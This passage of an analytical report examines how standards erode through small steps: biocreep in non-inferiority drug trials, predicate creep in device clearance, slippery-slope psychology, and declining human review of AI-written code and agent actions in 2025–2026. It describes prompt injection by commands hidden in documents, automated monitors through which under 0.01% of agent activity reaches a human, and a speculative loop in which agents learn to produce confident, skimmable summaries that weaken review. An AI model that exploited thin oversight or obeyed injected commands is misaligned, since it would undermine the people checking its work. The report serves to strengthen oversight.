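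By itself, the rule of keeping half the effect is very loose. Three drugs that each kept exactly half would take the hazard ratio from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05, which counts as ineffective. But such a decline was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson report in most detail, the typical new drug had a ratio of 1.36 and each trial ended after 100 bad outcomes. Only 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug, and none approved a harmful one. The median standard still had a ratio of 1.5 after the last trial. In the chains they plotted, the standard tended to rise and fall rather than decline steadily.

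One reason is that an approved drug became the new standard only if its estimated effect was higher than the old standard's. Another is that the trials were small, so the confidence intervals were wide and the test was hard to pass. If the first trial had estimated the first drug's effect correctly, the next drug would have had to look about 27% better than the first to pass. Each change of standard also added uncertainty about the effect over placebo, which made the test even harder.

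The results were worse when drugs lost their effect over time. To model this, Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed that the drugs work in some patients and do nothing in the rest. The share of trial patients who could benefit fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who had found a drug that worked stopped joining trials. The table gives the percentage of chains in which at least one ineffective drug was approved, for trials that ended after 100 bad outcomes.

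| Effect of each drug | Typical new drug | Uncertainty about the standard counted | Uncertainty ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ratio of 1.36 | 0.6% | – |
| Constant | Ratio of 1.17 | 6.0% | – |
| Declining | Ratio of 1.36 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Declining | Ratio of 1.17 | 16.3% | 30.7% |
| Declining | About 10% below the current standard | 19.2% | 35.2% |

A declining effect did little damage by itself if the new drugs were fairly good. It did much more when they were weak, or when they got weaker as the standard did. The third and fifth rows differ only in this last respect. In both, the typical new drug starts at about 1.36, but in the fifth row it stays about 10% below the current standard, which raised the failure rate from 1.9% to 19.2%.

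Ignoring the uncertainty about the standard roughly doubled most of these rates. Everson-Stewart and Emerson give 48% as the worst case in their text, but the highest figure in their table is 44%. The 44% is for a setting where drugs lost their effect, new drugs were usually a little worse than the standard, and the uncertainty was ignored. With correct statistics, the rate in the same setting was 23%.

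Larger trials helped much less when effects declined, because more patients reduce errors due to chance but don't correct an outdated estimate. In the worst case with constant effects, raising the number of bad outcomes per trial from 100 to 500 cut the share of chains with an ineffective drug from 6.0% to 1.0%. In the corresponding case with declining effects, the share fell only from 16.3% to 10.2%.

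An overestimate in the first trial also made later mistakes more likely. In the detailed setting with declining effects, the first drug's true ratio was about 1.5, but its estimated ratio averaged about 1.93 in chains that later approved an ineffective drug and about 1.74 in the others. A later drug could lose much of the real effect and still appear to keep half of the overestimated effect. This explanation is plausible, but the averages are rough because only 19 of the 1,000 chains in that setting approved an ineffective drug.

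### Whether drug effects stay constant

The constancy assumption is that a treatment works as well in a new trial as it did in earlier ones. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) tested this assumption on 236 reviews covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. It estimated that the latest trial in a review found an effect about 12% smaller than the earlier trials combined.

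That figure is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% reduction to a 1% increase. Any shrinkage may also be partly due to early trials overstating the effect, rather than to treatments getting worse. Duro and colleagues note that later trials tended to be larger, and that publication bias may have affected their sample. If the early estimate was too high from the start, or has since become too high, researchers running a chain of non-inferiority trials will overestimate the benefit of the current standard.

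Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, consider biocreep a real risk among new drugs that prevent migraine, because several similar ones are now on the market. They recommend basing margins at least partly on the original placebo trials of the comparison drug. This works like a fixed baseline, so small losses would still be counted each time the standard changes. But it relies on old results, so it doesn't help if the drug no longer works as well as it did then.

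A badly run trial can also make a worse treatment look acceptable. Sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments. This makes a drug more likely to fail an ordinary trial, which tries to show that the drug is better, but helps it pass a non-inferiority trial. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, points out that they have no internal check on whether they could have detected a difference.

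Patients who don't take their assigned treatment are a common cause of this. Mo and colleagues report that if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing a drug that is worse by the full margin can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In one trial they describe, people with rheumatoid arthritis either stayed on their full dose or reduced it when their disease was under control. Of the 121 patients assigned to reduce the dose, 45 stayed on continuous treatment, and 9 of the 59 assigned to continuous treatment reduced their dose. The researchers concluded that reducing the dose was non-inferior, but with so much switching, the two groups would have looked similar even if the reduction did some harm.

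### What real trials found

If biocreep were common, new treatments in non-inferiority trials should on average be worse than the ones they are compared with. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked for this in trials registered and carried out between 2000 and 2007. Using registered trials meant they didn't have to rely only on results that someone had chosen to publish, and they found final results for 63 of the 74 completed trials. To their surprise, the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent.

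Three years later, Gladstone and Vach (2014) reached a more worrying result in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. For each of 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 similar ones and counted how often a treatment declared non-inferior was actually worse than the current one. The median across the 174 trials was 56%.

These findings are compatible, mainly because the 56% depends on an assumption about how many new treatments are worse before any trial begins. Gladstone and Vach assumed 69% for their main result and also tried two other values.

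| Assumed share of new treatments that are worse | Average share that are worse among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

They acknowledge that the 50% assumption may be closest to the truth, since two studies of actual results, one of them their own, found average effects close to zero. On that assumption, most treatments that pass are better than the old ones.

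The word "worse" also covers even a small loss. If six of ten approved treatments each cured 1% fewer patients and the other four each cured 3% more, most would be worse, but the average cure rate would still improve.

The 2014 result therefore mostly shows how little the margins protect patients, while the 2011 result shows how patients fared in practice. They seem to have done well because many new treatments were good. The margins alone would not have kept out a series of poor ones. Researchers did choose stricter margins when more was at stake. In trials that measured deaths, the median chance that a passing treatment was worse was 41%, compared with 58% in other trials.

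Neither study followed a chain of successive treatments for one disease, so progress in other fields could have hidden a decline in one. Heart devices are a plausible place to look for such a decline. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, which reviews cardiology trials, raises the concern that makers test each generation of stents or heart valves only against the previous one. Some of the trials it reviews allowed a relative increase of more than 50% in bad outcomes, even though the new device had no clear advantage to make up for it.

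The review also describes bioresorbable scaffolds, which are stents that the body gradually absorbs. Doctors expected them to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents and to require a shorter course of medication. Several trials found them non-inferior on early complications, but the expected benefits turned out to be missing or even reversed. This failure happened in a single step rather than building up over several, because the trials measured early complications and the advantage was supposed to come later.

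### Chains of cleared devices

Drug trials at least measure whether patients get better. There is usually much less evidence for medical devices that need FDA review before sale, because in most cases the maker only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate, which may have reached the market the same way. When a maker changes its own device, the FDA's rule is to compare the new version with the last cleared one, but this doesn't prevent long chains of comparisons, because each newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for another.

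Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, call the result "predicate creep". In their example, the FDA cleared a system that tests for illegal drugs in 1995. In 2005, it cleared software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, on the grounds that the software was equivalent to the drug-testing system. In 2008, it cleared a test that identifies where a tumour began, on the grounds that the test was equivalent to the autoimmune software. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

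Hines and colleagues report that only 10% to 15% of these submissions contain any clinical data. In the simulated drug trials, researchers carried an estimate of the original effect from one comparison to the next. A chain of cleared devices usually has no such estimate, so it is closer to comparing each device only with the one before it.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons implant these to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia. For the 74 meshes with usable records, the median number of ancestors was 33, over an average of seven generations. The immediate predicates were only about four and a half years old on average. But nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes on sale before 1976, when makers didn't yet have to prove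 that a device was safe or effective.

A mesh with many ancestors isn't necessarily dangerous. It could be very different from its 1976 ancestor because makers kept improving it, and a close copy of a bad device would be bad too. To find out whether chains cause harm, researchers would have to compare what happened to patients.

Zargar and Carr's closest evidence on this is a count of recalls. Makers had recalled three of the ancestral meshes because flaws in their design or materials caused serious injuries. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16%, descended from at least one of these three. This is a good reason to check whether those twelve have the same flaws. But Zargar and Carr didn't compare complications between patients who received the twelve and patients who received the other 62, so it isn't known whether the twelve inherited anything harmful.

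Some chains have ended badly. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features, each resembling something in a different earlier device. It went on sale without a clinical trial of the combination, and the maker had to recall it because it shed metal particles. However, the main problem was the untested combination rather than a series of small losses.

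Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, and found 50 devices in 15 regulatory categories, including simple hand-held tools and a syringe. The recall counts they list for the robot's own versions don't rise steadily along the chain. A version cleared in 2002 had 18 recalls, one from April 2005 had 43, one from 2006 had 4, and the 2009 model had 24. These counts also depend on how many hospitals used each version and for how long, so they are weak evidence of whether safety got better or worse.

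Chains of AI devices are forming quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices using machine learning that the FDA authorised in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would add four or five links in a decade. About a third of the predicates didn't use machine learning.

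The study looked back only one generation, and public records may lack the data needed to detect a decline over several. Only 29% of the summaries reported both how often the device detects a disease that is present and how often it rules out one that is absent. Without both figures for every device in a chain, an outsider can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell from one device to the next.

### What carries over to the review of AI

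In the simulated drug trials, drift depended heavily on whether new drugs tended to be worse than the current standard. Drug developers usually hope to match or beat that standard, and the registered trials suggest that they often do. When review is cut, by contrast, engineers will usually catch fewer faults than before, unless they spend the saved time reviewing riskier changes. Cuts in review are therefore closest to the simulated setting where 19% of chains approved an ineffective drug despite correct statistics. The 19% figure doesn't apply to review, because it depends on the size of the trials and the rule about keeping half the effect. But the good average result in real drug trials is weak evidence that cuts in review will turn out well.

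The constancy assumption matters for review too. A company may know that its engineers caught 90% of serious faults made by last year's AI, but this year's model may make different ones. If full review misses nearly all of the new faults, a quick glance will look just as good in a trial and will pass. The company can guard against this by planting faults that careful reviewers normally catch. If the full-review group misses those too, the trial can't show that the looser arrangement is safe.

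Medical trials and trials of reduced review share another problem, which is that participants may switch between groups. Engineers told to skip certain changes may read them anyway during a trial, especially if they know that someone is counting faults. Reduced review would then look better during the trial than it will afterwards, when the engineers stop reading those changes.

An initial overestimate can mislead a company for years. Suppose it believes that full review catches 90% of serious faults when the true figure is 75%. If cuts then lower the rate by 10 points, the company will think review still catches 80%, when it catches only 65%. Errors in measuring each step also accumulate. If the company measures five successive losses separately, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total has a standard deviation of 2 × √5, or about 4.5 points. If it instead compared the latest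 arrangement directly with the original, as precisely as it measured each step, the standard deviation would be only 2 points.

Companies can make that direct comparison much more easily than drug researchers can. Researchers rely on chains because they can't ethically go back to giving patients a placebo. For a company, the equivalent of a placebo is no review, which it already knows catches nothing. It can also plant faults to compare its current arrangement with full review, as researchers have compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists.

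Research on how long to treat patients suggests a further improvement. Doctors who want to shorten a treatment could test a slightly shorter course, adopt it if it passes, and then test an even shorter one. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* warns that this can erode the cure rate through biocreep, and recommends testing all the durations in a single trial. A company could likewise randomly assign planted faults to several levels of review at once, such as reading every change, half of them, a quarter and a tenth. It would then see how the catch share falls as review shrinks, and could choose a level without resetting its reference.

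Comparing every change with a fixed baseline isn't enough if managers can keep proposing changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules for approving updates to medical AI. One rule compares every update with the first approved model, and another compares it with the current one. Both use an ordinary statistical test on each update, and neither controls the number of mistaken approvals over the whole series. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is a bigger problem for software than for drugs because a developer can produce another update in days.

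In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that performance often crept downwards under simple rules without such control. They designed stricter rules that limit bad approvals over the whole series, which reduced the risk without blocking many real improvements. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same, so they didn't test what happens when constancy fails. A company could apply the idea by requiring stronger evidence from a manager whose earlier proposals have failed, so that repeated attempts don't eventually succeed by luck.

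A wrong approval is probably also harder to reverse for a cut in human review than for a drug. When regulators approve a slightly worse drug, doctors can usually keep prescribing the old one, but a company that has reassigned its reviewers can't easily restore the earlier level of review.

The low rates of drift in the simulated drug trials also depend on every new drug having to pass a demanding test, but many cuts in review are made without any test. The reviewers who told Newman and colleagues that they now check only a few things in each change had not run a trial first, and nobody had set a margin for how many more faults could be missed.

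## Whether people notice gradual loss

When a company cuts human review without a trial, it relies on someone noticing if the results get worse. People who would refuse a rise from 10 escaped faults a month to 62 in one step might accept it in ten steps. Chance variation hides some of the rise from anyone who compares one month with the next. Psychologists have also studied whether people accept gradual changes even when they have enough information to object.

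### Jars of pennies

Gino and Bazerman (2009) described an experiment in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* that closely resembles the approval of review steps. They asked 76 people to check estimates of how much money was in a jar shown in photographs. The jar always held about $10 in pennies. To approve an estimate, a checker had to sign a statement that it was within 10% of the true amount.

Checkers earned 4% of every estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. A computer also checked one in ten estimates, chosen at random, and the checker lost $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was off by that much therefore earned 56 cents, minus an expected penalty of 50 cents, which was slightly more than the checker would have earned by honestly rejecting it.

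Half the checkers saw ten accurate estimates and then six inflated ones of about $14. The other half saw estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14, and then judged the same six inflated estimates. The group that saw the gradual climb approved 52% of those six, and the group that saw the sudden jump approved 24%.

Gino and Bazerman reported the same pattern in three more experiments, in which they varied what the checkers earned.

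| What checkers earned | People | Approved after a gradual climb | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of approved estimates | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| The same (only two inflated estimates) | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| The same (third experiment) | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| A flat fee (third experiment) | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct judgement | 65 | 19% | 3% |

Even taken at face value, these results don't show that people failed to notice the change. In the second experiment, checkers later estimated the money themselves and earned more for accurate answers. Those who had seen the gradual climb guessed $11.14 on average, about a dollar more than the other group's $10.23 but well below the $14 estimates they had been approving. Financial incentives seem to explain much of the remaining gap, since checkers who earned $1 for each correct judgement rejected 81% of the inflated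 estimates even after a gradual climb.

Relying on these numbers would be a mistake, though. In a February 2025 statement on the website Many Co-Authors, Bazerman writes that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He says he took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, and that it didn't confirm the original result. He also reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data.

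The failed replication removes the most direct experimental support for the claim that approvers let gradual decline through. But one failed replication doesn't prove that people notice gradual change as easily as sudden change.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes separate experiments on people's own cheating. Participants cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. This might apply to a manager who proposes ever larger cuts to human review, but the experiments didn't test whether anyone else would notice the cuts.

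### When the standard tightens

Gradual change can also make people stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 22 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some of the students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. By the end, these students were more likely to call a dot of a given colour blue than they had been at the start. Students who saw a steady mix of colours didn't change.

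The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid them to be consistent. It also appeared when people judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. In the last experiment, people reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

Similarly, as an AI improves and serious faults become rare, its reviewers might start recording awkward code as a serious fault. The company's count of serious faults would then fall more slowly than the true number, and the company might keep more review than it needs.

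When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue. A shift in this direction could make a gradual loss harder to notice when each step is compared only with the one before. As escaped faults rise from 10 a month to 100, the people who sort customers' complaints might begin to call only the worst ones serious, so the recorded rise would be smaller than the real one. But the effect may not depend on small steps, because people's judgements also shifted when the share of blue dots changed abruptly.

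### Rare faults and feedback

Research on searches for rare items seems at first to contradict the findings of Levari and colleagues. In a simulated baggage check, people missed a considerably larger share of guns and knives when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback explains at least part of the difference. They repeated the dot experiment online, with a plan registered in advance, and analysed the answers of 51 people. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiment. When people were told after every answer whether it was right, they did the opposite and missed more of the blue dots. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar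 results, except that people who started with feedback didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback can see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when few dots are blue, so they compensate by saying "blue" less. The point at which they were willing to say "blue" changed, but their ability to tell the colours apart hardly did.

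In the running example, 1% of the AI's changes are seriously faulty, so serious faults are rarer than the weapons in the baggage experiment. Reviewers probably also get lopsided feedback. An engineer who rejects a good change will soon hear from the colleague who needed it, but a missed fault might come to light months later or never. Reviewers would therefore learn mainly to raise fewer objections. Planting faults and telling reviewers which ones they missed would make the feedback more balanced.

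If a company plants 400 faults among 4,000 changes, about one change in ten is faulty. Faults are rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers would probably object more readily during the test, and the result would overstate the share of faults they usually catch. A comparison between two review arrangements would be less affected, provided both contain the same proportion of planted faults.

### How to display the baseline

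A manager who looks at a graph of escaped faults doesn't have to judge one case at a time, but the type of graph may affect how serious a decline seems. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed people climate records for a town. Some saw winter temperatures, which rose gradually, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming, but people who saw the lake record thought climate change had had more impact. The researchers attribute the difference to an illusion of sudden change.

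A company could similarly mark every month in which escaped faults exceeded its limit of 20. The table shows how often that would happen in the earlier example, if the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| Steps taken | Average escaped faults a month | Share of months above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 14 | 6% |
| 3 | 17 | 21% |
| 4 | 21 | 51% |
| 5 | 25 | 81% |

The average roughly doubles over the first four steps, while the share of months above the limit rises from almost none to about half. That increase would be hard to miss on a wall chart with a red square for each month above the limit.

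The chart depends on where the company sets the limit, and it is uninformative far from that limit. The first two steps barely show, and a month with 25 escaped faults looks the same as a month with 90. If Liu and colleagues are right about the illusion, the chart could also make managers look for a single bad decision when several small ones were the cause. The company should show the monthly counts next to the squares, starting from the first month.

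### When the people change

A decline can also go unnoticed because nobody stays long enough to see all of it. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. By the time the next generation started work, the stocks had shrunk, and the new scientists took the smaller stocks as normal. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

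The same thing could happen at the company in the example. Suppose three managers each stay for four steps. The first sees escaped faults rise from 10 a month to 21, the second from 21 to 43, and the third from 43 to 89. Each could remember perfectly and report truthfully that the number roughly doubled, but none would have seen it rise almost ninefold.

The main criticism of Pauly's essay is that he relied on anecdotes and didn't measure what his colleagues believed. Later researchers pointed out that confirming the syndrome requires independent evidence of decline as well as a difference between what old and young people remember, because the old may exaggerate how good things used to be. When researchers interviewed three generations of fishers in the Gulf of California, the older ones named many more species and fishing grounds as depleted. This fits Pauly's argument, but it concerns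 fishers' memories, and Pauly was worried about scientists who assess fish stocks.

Fisheries scientists often have no counts from before heavy fishing began, but a company can keep a written baseline.

### When people notice and carry on

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, engineers had come to accept damaged booster seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that they recorded the damage and concluded, by following NASA's own procedures, that the risk was acceptable. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

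Critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, think this explanation gives culture too much weight and power too little. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it because of the cold, but their managers overruled them. So at least some people recognised the danger in time. If Vaughan is right, a company that is reducing review should compare the latest results with the original standard. If Perrow is right, that comparison will achieve little unless someone who objects can also stop the next step.

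*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker interferes, for example by hiding commands in a document that an agent reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

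He is right that a clean record can be weak evidence, since a company can reduce its checks several times before a rare fault shows up. But the quoted passages give only an argument, with no data on how many companies have reduced oversight or whether they did so because earlier shortcuts had worked. A company might also have cut oversight to save money, or because it had tested the agent and found it reliable.

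### How one cut weakens the next judgement

Reviewers who check less may also become worse at checking. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which is that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, but still have to step in when it fails.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. The paper reviews other researchers' work and reports no new experiment. Some of that work found that people lost skill and became less vigilant after sustained use of AI. Other studies found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Developers have also described supervising agents as stultifying.

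From this evidence, Mitchell and colleagues infer that "oversight degrades the overseer". That seems plausible, but some of their evidence is indirect. One study they cite found decreased brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't test people reviewing AI's work. The developers' shortcuts show how they review now, but not that they used to review better. A more direct test would give the same reviewers work with planted faults every few months and compare their results with those of colleagues who still do the work by hand.

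Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop, which is the most speculative part of their argument. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users who approve quickly will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent will then produce more of them, which will make careful review harder still.

They consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes many actions that the user has to follow and authorise. This is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

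The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, makes a similar argument about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the feel for what is missing. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots relied on faulty automation and made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch the problem. This is evidence that trained people can trust automation too much, but not that the pilots' skill had declined.

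If reviewers do get worse, a pairwise rule will make the next cut in review look less harmful than it would have before. Suppose the company in the running example, which has 100 serious faults a month and a 20% rule, considers reading a random 90% of changes instead of all of them.

| Faults that engineers catch in what they read | Escaped with full reading | Escaped when reading 90% | Rise | 20% rule |
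|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 19 | 90% | Fails |
| 60% | 40 | 46 | 15% | Passes |

The cut passes only when the engineers are poor reviewers, because they then catch fewer faults in the changes that the company would stop reading. A company that let its engineers lose practice could therefore find that its own trials supported further cuts. With a fixed limit of 12 escaped faults, it would have had to deal with the engineers' decline before considering the proposal.

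Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to detect such a decline. A company can watch whether reviewers spend less time on each change while approving just as many, or whether they disagree with the agent less often. Fewer disagreements might also mean that the agent has improved, so the company needs to plant errors to tell the difference. If reviewers miss the planted errors, the company can give them a break, other work or more training. Reviewers can also keep in practice by regularly doing the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to evaluate performance.

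### Experts with records

The volunteers in these experiments judged unfamiliar pictures or proposals, usually in a single session and without a record to consult. But software engineers know their subject and can look up last year's faults. So the experiments give little reason to think that engineers would miss a rise from 10 escaped faults to 62 if someone showed them both numbers.

Expertise probably helps less with finding faults. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which experts, like other people, were less likely to find targets when the targets were rare. Records are also limited because they contain people's judgements. If reviewers have gradually changed what they call a serious fault, this year's count measures something different from the first year's.

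A company can test whether its reviewers' standard has changed by taking 50 faults from its first year and 50 from the current one, removing the dates, and asking its reviewers to grade all 100. If reviewers originally called 40 of the old faults serious and now call only 30 serious, the standard has loosened. The company should then regrade a larger sample from both years by one written standard before it compares the two years' totals.

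## What has happened to human review of AI in 2025 and 2026

If the argument about small steps describes companies well, they have cut human review in stages, compared each stage with the one before, and seldom reversed a cut. For software, there is fairly good evidence that people now review a smaller share of the AI's work. There is much less evidence about what companies compared the cuts with, or whether they would reverse one that did gradual harm.

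### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company had 802 developers over the whole period. Among the 564 active for at least three months, the average number of merged pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

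Human review didn't keep up, and AI took over much of the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The reviewers were working harder than before. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the 89% figure applies to early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests at that time and skipped 11. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100. People reviewed about 211 of them, more than twice as many as before, and skipped about 99, nine times as many as before.

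This case only partly fits the pattern of reducing human review step by step. Late in the period, the company did take such a step when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. But the share of work reviewed by humans had already been shrinking because the AI tools produced more than the reviewers could read. A rule that applied only when a manager proposed a cut in review would have missed that part of the decline, whereas a required minimum share of human-reviewed changes would have caught it.

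The delays followed a similar pattern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The company had shortened the overall wait by letting more work bypass the reviewers. This fits the prediction that an overloaded queue strengthens the case for the next cut in review, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the queue caused the cut.

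He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written changes, developers opened more bug fixes, but new features rose by about the same amount. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and incidents. Developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault.

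If serious faults were as common in the changes that people skipped as in the others, the review figures suggest that human reviewers could have caught at most 68% of them by the end, down from at most 89%. The figures don't show the actual share, but it was probably well below both limits, since half of all pull requests received only an approval without comment. The AI reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people missed.

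### Whether other software teams are doing the same

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People usually reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. For contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among a fixed group of active code repositories, it fell only to a median of 40%. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from new projects that never had much review, rather than from teams that cut theirs.

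Other studies give even lower rates of review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so people probably did look at some of this work. Each study covers only a single period, so neither shows that review has declined.

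Newman and colleagues also asked developers how they use AI in review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments for a person to check, depending on the type of use, and 13% to 23% had it comment without a person involved. Their interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they have more pull requests to review, as seems to have happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Approving less and interrupting more

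Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose gradually to over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

The study compares users with different amounts of experience, and they may have differed from the beginning, so the pattern may not reflect a series of small steps. People who trust the tool are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked.

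Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't measure how many more mistakes users caught, because not every interruption is a response to a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

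Anthropic's figures for its own staff give some support to people who expect to reduce review as AI improves. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. But even with a higher success rate, the number of serious faults could have stayed the same, or risen if staff also gave Claude more work.

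The study also found less human involvement in more complex work. Among customers who built their own tools on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't always riskier, and they can involve more actions, which makes it harder to approve each one. Still, an organisation can't assume that riskier work will automatically get more review.

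A survey by JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to computer systems, points to a faster decline. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review an AI's high-risk actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let AI take such actions with no human involvement rose from 11% to 26%.

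JumpCloud has a commercial interest in this result, and its article omits the number of respondents and how the company chose them. Even with only 100 organisations in each round, a drop of 15 points would be about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it, but a different mix of organisations in the second round easily could. If the same organisations did move from the first group to the second, they took a large step, from mandatory review to none within six months.

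### Review inside AI companies

Developers of advanced AI also use agents for their own research, and mostly have other AI systems check what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from companies' published figures that less than 0.01% of this activity reaches a human safety reviewer. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came out in November 2026.

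Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, of which people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of records of agents' coding work went on to further review.

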